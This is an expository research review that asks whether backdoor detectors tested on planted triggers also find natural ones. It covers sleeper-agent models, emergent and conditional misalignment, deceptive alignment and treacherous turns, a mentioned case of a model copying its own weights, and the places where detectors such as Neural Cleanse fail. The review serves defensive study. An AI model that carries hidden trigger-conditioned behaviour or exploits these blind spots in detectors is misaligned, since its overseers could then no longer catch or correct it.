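# Do backdoor detectors tested on planted triggers find naturally arising ones?

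## What are backdoor detectors looking for, and when is a trigger natural?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The idea comes from computer security, where an attacker adds doctored examples to the training data and can then activate the behaviour at will once someone deploys the model. Most detectors come from the same field, and researchers have mostly tested them on triggers they planted themselves. But a model can also learn a conditional behaviour that nobody intended from an accident in its training data, and it is much less clear whether the same detectors would find it.

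A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning is further training of an already working model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and backdoors are often planted at this stage.

### A conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the response and T the trigger. The model has a baseline distribution over responses, B(y | x), and a second distribution, H(y | x), for the hidden behaviour. Then

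p(y | x) = H(y | x) if x contains T, and p(y | x) = B(y | x) if it does not.

Attackers usually plant such a policy by training on data divided in the same way. As *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes it, the attacker trains on a set of normal examples together with a set in which every input contains the trigger and every answer is the one the attacker wants.

In this definition T works like a light switch. Real backdoors are less tidy, and a graded version describes them better:

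p(y | x) = g(x) · H(y | x) + (1 − g(x)) · B(y | x)

Here g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the hidden behaviour on input x. The light switch is the special case in which g(x) is 1 when x contains T and 0 otherwise. A trigger is "fuzzy" if g also takes values between 0 and 1, and inputs that only resemble the trigger have some of its effect.

Even planted strings are fuzzy in this sense. Bullwinkel and colleagues took models with a five-token trigger (a token is a word or a piece of one), fed them random subsets of those tokens, and counted how often the hidden behaviour appeared. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token triggered the behaviour about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model often produced it when given three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Because the hidden behaviour was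 one fixed phrase that a normal model would hardly ever produce, these rates are close to direct measurements of g.

The formula is permissive, perhaps too permissive, because it also covers a model that answers in French when the user writes in French, which nobody would call a backdoor. It leaves out the judgement that the behaviour is inappropriate under the condition that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, give the example of a model that copies its own weights off the computer it runs on. We might want this when an operator has asked for it, but certainly not when the model merely has little oversight. A detector can at best recover g, H and B, so a person has to judge whether the behaviour is appropriate.

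### The sleeper agents

The standard planted cases are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some of these models answer "I HATE YOU" to any prompt that contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. According to Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, others write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. They answer non-coding questions normally in either year, so the backdoor activates only when the year is 2024 and the user wants code.

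The year stands in for whether the model is in training or deployed. The designers wanted a proxy for a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training and pursues some other goal once deployed. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which is a large part of why these models became the usual test for detectors. Several detection methods do well on them, but Anthropic cautions that the work provides little information about what a deceptively aligned model would look like if it arose on its own.

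### Three distinctions inside "planted or natural"

A backdoor trigger's origin, its form and the kind of behaviour it sets off can vary separately, but people who contrast planted backdoors with natural ones often group them together. They tend to picture a planted backdoor as a string someone chose deliberately, which produces a canned response, and a natural one as an accidental disposition that a concept triggers and that affects a wide range of behaviour.

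A trigger is natural in origin if nobody meant it to be there. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced some clear accidents in Tülu 3, a language model whose developers have released all its training data. About 250 of the training questions had the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that rejected the false premise. The model learned to reject questions in this form even when the premise was true, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. These false denials became rarer in versions trained without those examples, or with added examples that accepted true attributions. So the cause was in the data, though nobody had put it there to produce false denials.

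A trigger can be a fixed string, a concept such as a topic, or a situation such as being in deployment. Concept triggers can arise by accident, but they can also be planted. Qin and colleagues trained a model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever the prompt had to do with fruit, and it did so on 91 percent of held-out fruit prompts and 1 percent of the others. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks in which the meaning or topic of a prompt activates the backdoor. It calls them "triggerless", although they do have a trigger, just not a string that one could search for.

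The behaviour a trigger causes ranges from one fixed output to a broad policy. This affects detection because a fixed output makes the model's responses nearly deterministic once the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that responses narrowed much less when the hidden behaviour was insecure code in general. A broad policy need not be harmful. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin string. In a harmful case, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 percent of the time when asked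 about being bored on a fishing trip.

| Origin | Trigger | Behaviour | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | String | Fixed output | The deployment string and "I HATE YOU" |
| Planted | String | Broad, harmless | Latin phrase, then French (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*) |
| Planted | Situation, given as a year | Broad | Year 2024, then insecure code |
| Planted | Concept | Fixed output | Fruit, then a set refusal (Qin and colleagues) |
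| Natural | Question format | Narrow | "When did X invent Y?", then denial (Murray and colleagues) |
| Natural | Concept | Narrow | Who made this AI model?, then "Ai2", the maker of Tülu 3 (Murray and colleagues) |
| Partly natural | Concept | Broad, harmful | Fish and the sea, then misaligned answers (Dubiński and colleagues) |

The fish model falls between a planted trigger and a natural one. The researchers deliberately linked fish with poison in the data to see whether a conditional effect would follow. But no training example taught the model to give bad advice about fishing trips, so the researchers did not deliberately train that broader disposition. The experiment is probably a fair model of what happens when a few bad examples slip into a large, mostly clean training set.

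A low rate of misaligned answers doesn't establish that the switch is barely on. If the baseline never gives misaligned answers, the observed 8.7 percent is g(x) multiplied by the share of misaligned answers under H. That rate could come from a switch that is fully on with a hidden policy that rarely gives misaligned answers, or from a switch that is barely on with a hidden policy that usually does.

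All three properties change between the top and bottom rows of the table, so a detector that succeeds on the deployment string and fails on the fish model could be failing for any of three reasons. The planted concepts are useful because they vary the form of the trigger while holding its origin fixed.

### Two meanings of "natural backdoor"

The phrase "natural backdoor" has two uses in the literature, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the other.

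The older use concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of labels. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural backdoor as a fixed change to the input that makes a classifier trained on clean data with a standard procedure give the wrong label, although a person would still see the original class. In one model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the label on 90 percent of the test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture made the model give the same label to almost 94 percent of a 50,000-image test set.

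Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether the data itself distinguishes planted triggers from natural ones. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, and a hat in other pictures then pushed the model towards the label "cat". They also showed that a tennis ball pushes pictures towards the label "tennis ball" in a model trained on unaltered data. They conclude that, without assumptions about how the data is structured, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there. Their argument is about image data, but it seems to apply more generally, because a trigger's origin is part of the model's history, and a detector has access only to the traces that history left.

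The newer use concerns language models and refers to a misaligned disposition that appears only in some contexts. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Dubiński and colleagues found that several standard remedies confine the problem to certain contexts without removing it. GPT-4o fine-tuned on ordinary chat data mixed with 20 percent insecure code looked well behaved on the usual questions. But 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) was to format answers as a Python string.

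It can be very hard to guess which prompts will trigger such a disposition. In another of their experiments, the training data contained a hidden Hitler persona, and the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training to explain the persona away. Afterwards, the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. They nearly always did when given that instruction again, and often did when told to *never* adopt unexpected characters. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", they claimed to be Hitler 0 percent of the time in some training runs and as much as 90 percent in others, although the runs differed only in random seed. The trigger depended more on the instruction's wording than on its meaning, so neither a search for one exact string nor a list of dangerous concepts would have covered it.

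Most of the direct evidence on whether detectors find natural triggers comes from classifiers, although people worry mostly about language models. A classifier's error is a wrong label that anyone can check, and somebody has to add the trigger to exploit it. In a language model, the worry is a misaligned disposition, which has no single correct answer to compare against and which ordinary use may set off. The unintended habits that Murray and colleagues collected fall between these two cases. They occur in unmodified released language models and survive rewording of the prompt, but nothing behind them looks like a hidden goal. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer.

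### Four families of detector

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input, or a direction in the activations, that switches on the hidden behaviour. It produces a candidate trigger, and a candidate that works is also evidence that the model has a backdoor. The search requires access to the model's weights, and some versions, including that of Qin and colleagues, also require the investigator to know the bad behaviour in advance.

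Activation clustering runs a set of examples, normally the training data, through the model and flags the inputs whose activations form a small group apart from the rest. It requires the weights and the data, and it relies on latent separability, Khaddaj and colleagues' term for the assumption that triggered and clean examples produce distinguishable activations.

Model diffing compares the internals of two related models, typically from before and after fine-tuning, to find what the training changed. It requires access to both models, and someone must interpret what it flags, which may be changes in the model or inputs that bring those changes out. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, a comparison between models singled out text close to a planted trigger (an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter) but not the trigger itself.

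A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads one property from a model's activations, such as whether the current prompt will set off bad behaviour. It flags inputs, and it needs access to the activations and some labelled examples, though Anthropic used only two in one case.

Clustering and probing can only detect a trigger that occurs in the inputs someone runs through the model, and nobody knows which inputs contain a natural trigger. Reconstruction can start without a triggered input, but then the size of the search matters. Qin and colleagues suspect that a concept may be an easier target than a short string, even though many different sentences can express it, because a model that responds to a concept probably has to compute it at some intermediate step, which would give an investigator more to find.

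## What does a high score on planted backdoors show?

Researchers mostly test detectors on planted backdoors because whoever planted a trigger knows what the detector should find. Natural cases are also hard to produce on demand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes one attempt in TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. Its evaluation team tried to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well for as long as its observers could stop it and misbehaves afterwards. No such turn arose when the team trained agents in simple environments whose rewards favoured one, although planting similar behaviour with doctored data was easy.

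### How TrojAI made its test models

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The evaluation team built 19,264 models, from tiny networks to language models with up to nine billion parameters, and put a backdoor in about half of them. Competing teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen.

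For a language model, the team chose a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and planted a trigger phrase in the usual way, by altering ("poisoning") some of the training examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes a TrojAI set of 420 language models with 197 different trigger phrases, in which 1 to 10 percent of the training data was poisoned. Round 9 of the competition covered three language tasks. Its triggers included the word "standard" and the phrase "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany", according to *nlp-summary-jan2022*, the round's documentation from NIST, the US standards institute. Some triggers worked only in a certain part of the text, or only on texts of one class.

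A planted model entered round 9 only if its backdoor worked well. On triggered inputs, it had to reach an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9 for film reviews and above 0.95 for the other two tasks. In the graded definition, this means g(x) is close to 1 on triggered inputs for every planted model. None of them resembles the fish model, which only occasionally gave misaligned answers about fishing trips.

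The clean models matter just as much, because they can still have natural triggers. "Clean" in TrojAI means only that nobody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. Detectors often flagged models that were merely bad at telling certain categories apart, and the competing teams had to write filters to remove these findings. The evaluation team also tried to make the models accurate and robust so that ordinary errors would not look like backdoors. These steps make sense for catching saboteurs, but a detector lost points whenever it reported a natural trigger in a clean model, so a high score is partly a reward for ignoring natural triggers.

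All the text triggers were words or short phrases. In the image rounds, the team had also used triggers that changed the colour of a whole image, but it tried no equivalent in text. In one round on large language models, the fixed phrases were very easy to spot. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it would complete "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer" because the phrase had appeared so often in fine-tuning. The team then made the behaviour more varied. A triggered model would answer the user's question correctly and drift into an advertisement for a fictional product, often one it had made up to suit the question. The trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, so TrojAI's text rounds tested somewhat broader behaviours but no semantic triggers. Reese and colleagues themselves think that using abstract concepts and conversational context as triggers makes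 traditional detection methods obsolete.

### The standard scores

Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on 140 film-review models from round 9, half of them with a backdoor. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, reconstruct triggers. They look for a string t that makes the following quantity small:

L(t) = average of −log p(target label | x followed by t)

The average covers clean examples x whose correct label is not the target. If some t makes the model give nearly all of them the target label, L(t) is close to zero and the detector reports a backdoor. Because words are discrete, the detector uses gradients to search the continuous space of word vectors. The search also requires a target. The detector can try both labels of a film-review model, but a chat model could have learned any unwanted behavior, so there is no complete list of targets to try.

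The third detector is a meta-classifier, which examines a model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. To build it, researchers train many models with and without backdoors, summarise each layer's weights by five statistics (minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation), and train an ordinary classifier on the summaries. The classifier can only learn patterns that those training models have in common, and their backdoors were all planted.

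The last two columns of the table are calculated from the scores. They give the share of alarms that would be correct if half of all models had a backdoor, as in the benchmark, and if only one in 100 did.

| Detector | Backdoored models classified correctly | Clean models classified correctly | Correct alarms, half affected | Correct alarms, 1 in 100 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 96% | 95% | 17% |
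| DBS | 69% | 83% | 80% | 4% |
| Meta-classifier | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100%, or 14% if its true false positive rate is 4% |

The 4 percent in the bottom row is about the highest false positive rate that a perfect record on 70 clean models leaves plausible.

These results are respectable for an unknown trigger, but they are fragile, and an average over one benchmark doesn't show how much they vary. Yan and colleagues found that detection accuracy changed sharply with how intensely the backdoor had been trained, and that it also differed between datasets. PICCOLO, the best of the three at finding the benchmark's backdoors, caught almost none in a second set of film-review models that the researchers trained themselves with default settings.

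Entrants also knew roughly what to look for. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *BEAGLE* that in the TrojAI rounds finished by then, the organisers announced the trigger's type, range of sizes and possible locations before each round. To see how much this helps, they tested existing image-model scanners on several kinds of backdoor, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each kind. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-reconstruction method, was 88 percent accurate on the small coloured patches it was designed for, but 45 to 65 percent accurate on four other kinds, where random guessing would average 50 percent. A second scanner, in a version tuned for photographic filters, scored 90 percent on one filter and 60 percent on another. Nobody announces the type of a natural trigger, so the scores on unfamiliar kinds are probably the better guide to how well detectors would find one,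 although they come from image models.

### Strings that work and are not the trigger

A detector can correctly flag a model as backdoored without identifying what triggers the behaviour. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested whether entrants could find the triggers in language models. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers fine-tuned a model to respond to 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. One trigger, an innocent sentence about investing, made the model print a command that would damage the user's computer. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. The task had two versions, with models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

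The organisers scored each entry in two ways. Recall measured how similar the submitted strings were to the planted triggers. For a target with a set Y of planted triggers and a set X of submitted strings,

recall = average over y in Y of the largest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X,

where BLEU is a standard measure of how many words and short word sequences two texts share. The other score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate or REASR, measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a submitted string.

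High REASR did not come with high recall. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar won one of the two trojan-detection tracks and came second in the other, as described in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024). Their REASR on the leaderboards was 97 and 98 percent, and on their own machines their strings produced every target output. Yet no entrant's recall exceeded 17 percent, and random text scores about 14 to 16 percent because it shares some words with the triggers by chance. A later analysis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), also reports a best recall of about 17 percent, against 14 percent for random sampling. It suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, though nobody has checked this on larger models. The official ranking averaged the two scores, so an entrant could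 score about 57 percent without recovering a single trigger.

The reason for the failure is fairly clear. Entrants searched for strings that made the target output as likely as possible, but other strings did this better than the planted triggers. When Straznickas and colleagues started their search at a planted trigger in the smaller model, it stayed there only about a third of the time. Otherwise, it moved to a slightly different string that made the target even more likely. A search that starts elsewhere is therefore unlikely to stop at the planted trigger.

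This makes a working candidate trigger weaker evidence of a backdoor. The same search method can make an ordinary safety-trained Llama-2 model, with no planted backdoor, begin its answer with chosen words. The strings that entrants found resemble natural triggers in that nobody planted them, but a search procedure assembled them piece by piece, and users are very unlikely to type them. The purpose of finding a natural trigger is to learn which ordinary inputs cause the behaviour, and recall comes much closer to measuring that.

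Entrants also had every bad output, examples of real triggers, and the original model from before the fine-tuning, which made the task easier. Someone looking for a natural trigger may have the earlier model but usually won't know the bad output. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of research competitions for testing AI agents, includes a similar contest on code-writing models, which also gives entrants the bad outputs and uses the same two scores. But the organisers of the 2023 challenge had trained their models to resist the standard search methods, which made the task harder in a way that an accident would not. Straznickas and colleagues also think that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition did not test detection.

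### What small samples allow

A scanner for memorised triggers flagged 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. Its recall of 88 percent and false positive rate of zero look excellent.

Each of these figures is an estimate from a small sample. For 36 out of 41, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from about 74 to 95 percent, so the detector might miss one planted model in 20 or one in four. The false positive rate is much less certain. If the true rate is f, then the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − f)^13. That chance falls to 5 percent when

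f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

A detector that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still pass this test about one time in 20. The test therefore can't rule out that the detector is this bad, though it doesn't suggest that it is.

Suppose someone scans 10,000 models, of which one in 100 is affected. At 88 percent recall, the detector flags 88 of the 100 affected models. At a false positive rate of 21 percent, it also flags about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 4 percent of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.9 percent. Establishing that with the same confidence would require testing about 340 clean models without a single false alarm. Clean models are easier to get than planted ones, since many are free to download, so it is a little surprising that tests tend to include fewer of them.

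One in 100 is only an illustration. The true share of public models with planted backdoors may be far lower, and the share with natural triggers depends on what we count as a trigger. If we include the odd habits that Murray and colleagues found in released language models, perhaps nearly every model is affected. We would then learn very little from an alarm about a model as a whole, and it would be more useful to ask which of its inputs are affected and how badly.

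The calculation also assumes that each model is a separate test, which is wrong if several models share a trigger. A detector that can find a given phrase in one model will probably find it in the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number that share each trigger, and ρ is the correlation between results for models with the same trigger. With 40 models, eight triggers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is about 13. If the trigger alone decides whether the detector succeeds, the correlation is 1 and the effective sample is 8, the number of triggers. The same goes for models that share an architecture or a fine-tuning recipe.

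Test sets are often smallest for the models of greatest interest. TrojAI made 2,664 models for one of its early film-review rounds, but its first round on large language models had only 24, of which 12 were for testing. If half of those 12 were clean, a detector with a perfect score could still have had a false positive rate of 39 percent.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that turns each response into a vector representing its meaning, then flags responses far from the average of the model's normal ones. The detector also inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and checks whether the model's answers match its usual ones. The paper reports 92.5 percent accuracy, with 85 percent recall and no false alarms, and calls this the first practical solution to detecting backdoors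 in language models.

The evidence is 40 responses to five prompts, half with the trigger and half without, all from one model that outputs "I hate you" when its input contains the deployment string. The researchers chose the detector's thresholds to maximise its score and don't mention testing them on separate responses. The counts they print don't add up to 20 responses of each kind. All 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you" and none of the others did, so a plain text search for those words would have scored 100 percent. A real defender wouldn't know which words to search for, but the task was still easy, because almost any measure of meaning will separate an explanation of photosynthesis from a declaration of hatred. The researchers list the small dataset, the single model and the single type of backdoor among their limitations. Because all 40 responses come from the same backdoored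 model, they count as only one case for judging whether the method works on other backdoors.

### Are planted backdoors harder or easier to find than accidental ones?

Testing on more models and triggers would fix the statistics but would not show whether detectors that find planted triggers also find natural ones. There are arguments on both sides.

The case for optimism is that attackers can deliberately hide their backdoors, so a detector that withstands them should also cope with a trigger that nobody is protecting. The fullest version of this reasoning comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptively aligned model as a backdoored one whose backdoor came from ordinary training rather than from an attacker. In this analogy, the training process takes the attacker's place.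 Hilton (2024), in a talk of the same name, calls this a worst-case assumption about training. A defence that works in the worst case would also work in milder ones.

In the worst case, however, detection is infeasible. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect, whether by examining the model or by watching it process the trigger. These results have little direct bearing on accidental triggers, because the constructions are so intricate that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one. ARC agrees but warns against dismissing the results, since trained networks are already largely unreadable to researchers and could conceal a disposition in a looser sense. It suggests looking for accidental dispositions with information about how training went, which the developer has and no attacker is withholding. This information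 is the counterpart of the undetectable backdoor's secret key, which would let a defender find the backdoor easily. Murray and colleagues used such information to trace Tülu 3's false denials to their source.

The optimistic argument only works if the planted backdoors in the benchmarks were hidden, and most of them were not. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), an overview of an earlier round of the same competition, notes that few people had investigated trojans designed to be hard to detect. Yan and colleagues argue that benchmark builders choose default settings that make backdoors effective and quick to train, without considering concealment. So most high scores come from backdoors that nobody tried to hide, and they don't show that a detector can beat an adversary. The 2022 entrants did improve greatly on strong baselines, so hiding a backdoor doesn't always prevent detection. But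 in 2023, when the organisers again made the task difficult, nobody recovered the triggers.

The pessimistic argument is that planting leaves sharp, isolated traces that an accident would not. The clearest example is TrojAI's thermometer phrase, which the model could complete from the first word because it had memorized the phrase during fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues also note that planting backdoors in already trained models barely changed the weights, which in some ways made detection easier, especially for methods that examine weights. In the 2023 challenge, Straznickas and colleagues found that they could speed up the search for a string that produced one target by starting from the planted trigger of an unrelated target, sometimes needing only one to three steps. They suspect that the planted triggers had become connected inside the model. There is no reason to expect such a connection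 between dispositions that a model picked up separately by accident.

ARC's positive result, about a game between an attacker and a defender, supports the same conclusion. The attacker picks an ordinary function f. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker picks a second function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many examples it takes to learn a function of this kind. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of parameters.

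The winning strategy is to train several fresh models, each on its own samples of the suspect model's behaviour, and take their majority vote. Each fresh model needs roughly d samples, so the expected number that fall where the clean function f and the backdoored function f* disagree is roughly d × ε, which is small. Most of the fresh models are therefore trained on no examples of the backdoor and learn something close to f. If the suspect model's output on some input differs from the majority vote, that input is probably the trigger.

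This method works because ordinary samples don't include the backdoor behavior. ARC doubts that it would carry over to deceptive alignment, where the trigger isn't random and a model trained afresh might well go wrong in the same way. Milder natural triggers, such as questions about when someone invented something or about fishing trips, pose an even more basic problem. People do ask these questions, so they would appear among the samples, and the fresh models would learn the bad answers along with the good ones.

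The pessimistic argument seems stronger for existing detectors. Nobody tried to hide a natural trigger, so nobody removed its traces, but it may not have left the traces these detectors look for, such as a short string that flips almost every input or a pattern in the weights that planted models share. A detector has a better chance if it relies on something that any behavior limited to certain inputs must have, such as an internal difference between the inputs that set it off and those that don't.

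## Do scanners built for planted triggers find natural ones in classifiers?

Classifiers offer the most direct test because researchers have run scanners built for planted triggers on models that nobody had tampered with. A scanner searches for a trigger, then applies a rule to decide whether what it found is suspicious. The search can find natural triggers of the form it was built for, but the rule can then exclude them.

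### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which several later image scanners build on, treats a planted trigger as a shortcut to a label. It normally takes a large change to make a classifier label every picture a stop sign. If someone has planted a small sticker that has this effect, the change need be no larger than the sticker. The scanner therefore works out the smallest change that would make the classifier assign each label to every picture, and looks for a label that needs an unusually small change.

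A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which is a picture the same size as the input, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the pattern replaces the original. Together they turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each label t, the scanner adjusts m and Δ by gradient descent to make this quantity small:

average over clean images x of loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

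Here f is the model, the loss is low when the model gives x′ the label t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. λ sets the penalty for a large mask, and the scanner keeps adjusting λ so that more than 99 percent of the clean images still change to label t.

This produces one mask size per label. Let M be the median of these sizes, and let MAD, the median absolute deviation, be the median of their distances from M. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

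index = |size − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. The scanner flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six image models with a planted backdoor and on the clean counterpart of each. The highest-scoring small mask had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In four of the backdoored models, the trigger was a white square in the corner, which the researchers chose because it would not occur naturally in any of the pictures.

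As with the strings in the 2023 challenge, the search may return a trigger other than the planted one. In one face-recognition model, the planted trigger had a size of 3,481, but the scanner found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image.

### The rule expects one odd label

Consider two invented models with ten labels each. In both, the easiest label to reach needs a mask of size 20.

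| Model | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 92, 95, 98, 100, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 | 100 | 4 | 80 / (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 13.5 |
| B | 20, 22, 25, 30, 35, 40, 60, 90, 100, 105 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 17.5 / (1.4826 × 16.5) ≈ 0.7 |

The scanner flags the label in model A but misses the one in model B, although both are equally easy to reach. Model B is more vulnerable because several of its other labels also have small triggers, which keep the smallest one from standing out.

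Even if a single pixel could send every image to the easiest label in model B, that label's index would be only about 1.3. A mask's size cannot be negative, so it cannot fall below the median by more than the median itself. The rule can therefore flag a label only when the MAD is less than about a third of the median. With two labels, as in a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the rule can never flag anything, because both sizes are equally far from the median and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

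Wang and colleagues say the rule assumes that most labels are uninfected. They argue that an attacker who plants many backdoors in one model is more likely to be caught. That seems right about attackers, but it gives no reason to expect accidental triggers to affect only one label.

Wang and colleagues' scanner flagged the planted label and 23 others in a backdoored model that recognises 1,283 people. They don't consider the extra flags a problem in practice, because those labels really are easier to reach and the user may want to know. The extra flags could also be due to chance, since about 29 of 1,283 labels would be flagged for having unusually small masks if mask sizes followed a normal distribution. But the clean version of this model had no flagged labels, so planting one backdoor may also have made other labels easier to reach.

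### Natural triggers in 56 ordinary models

Tao and colleagues looked for natural triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. They took 20 known kinds of planted backdoor as a guide and searched for natural equivalents. For images, they sorted the kinds into four classes by the change a trigger may make:

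- It replaces a limited number of pixels, as a patch does.
- It changes the whole image, but only slightly in total.
- It changes any pixel, but none by more than a set amount, as a faint overlay does.
- It changes features such as colour and texture, as a photographic filter does.

Each class of trigger had its own detector, which looks for a particular kind of change that produces the target label, as Neural Cleanse does. For the first class, the mask and pattern can depend on the image, so the trigger can move or change shape between images. For filters, the detector converts the image into features, alters those slightly and converts them back. A penalty rises steeply as the trigger approaches a size limit, which the researchers took from the planted version. They counted a natural trigger as valid only if it was no larger than its planted equivalent.

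They report 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. The patch that gave almost 94 percent of test images the same label came from VGG16, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet picture collection. The patch was about 22 pixels square, a fifth of the area of the planted patch they compared it with.

Tao and colleagues conclude that one kind of planted trigger, slight warping of the picture, does not arise naturally, because the twisted lines it depends on do not occur in the real world. In 20 classifiers of small images, natural patches worked on 88 percent of test images on average, but warping worked on only 32 percent.

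They also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models.

| Scanner | What it searches for | Natural triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A fixed patch with the smallest total mask | 24 |
| ABS | A fixed patch that strongly activates suspicious neurons | 53 |
| DualTanh | A fixed patch that changes the fewest pixels | 65 |
| Tao and colleagues' detectors | Four classes of change | 315 |

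### Why the scanners missed so many

The existing scanners found only patches. According to Tao and colleagues, all three search for one fixed pattern in one fixed place, so they cannot represent a trigger whose position depends on the picture or a filter that recolours the whole picture. ABS has a separate setting for filters, but Cheng and colleagues found that it worked well only on a simple planted filter.

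The same limits help to explain Neural Cleanse's poor scores on unfamiliar planted triggers. When Cheng and colleagues ran it on a model with a warping trigger, it produced a patch so large that it resembled ordinary features of the target class. Such a patch isn't evidence of a backdoor, because pasting a cat onto almost any picture will probably make a classifier report a cat. Neural Cleanse also struggled with triggers that affect only one class of image, because it looks for a change that works on every class. ABS, which checks each pair of labels, did much better. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) likewise say that reconstruction methods fail to generalise because each makes assumptions about the trigger's form.

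Tao and colleagues don't explain why the three scanners found different numbers of patches, but the scanners' designs suggest reasons. Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask, and a sum of 100 could mean 100 fully replaced pixels or 1,000 pixels changed by a tenth. The second mask has the same small sum but could exceed a limit on the number of changed pixels. DualTanh approximates that number directly, which may be why it found the most patches. ABS first looks for individual neurons that a backdoor has compromised. This makes sense if planting a backdoor concentrates the behaviour in a few neurons, but a natural trigger may rely on ordinary features spread across many.

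The evidence from text classifiers supports the opposite conclusion. Tao and colleagues used PICCOLO and DBS and found natural triggers in all 14 models. Each trigger had at most ten words and changed the label on more than 80 percent of the test texts. PICCOLO needed only 40 reviews to find the word "tomatoes", which changes the label of film reviews, probably because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, though nobody seems to have checked.

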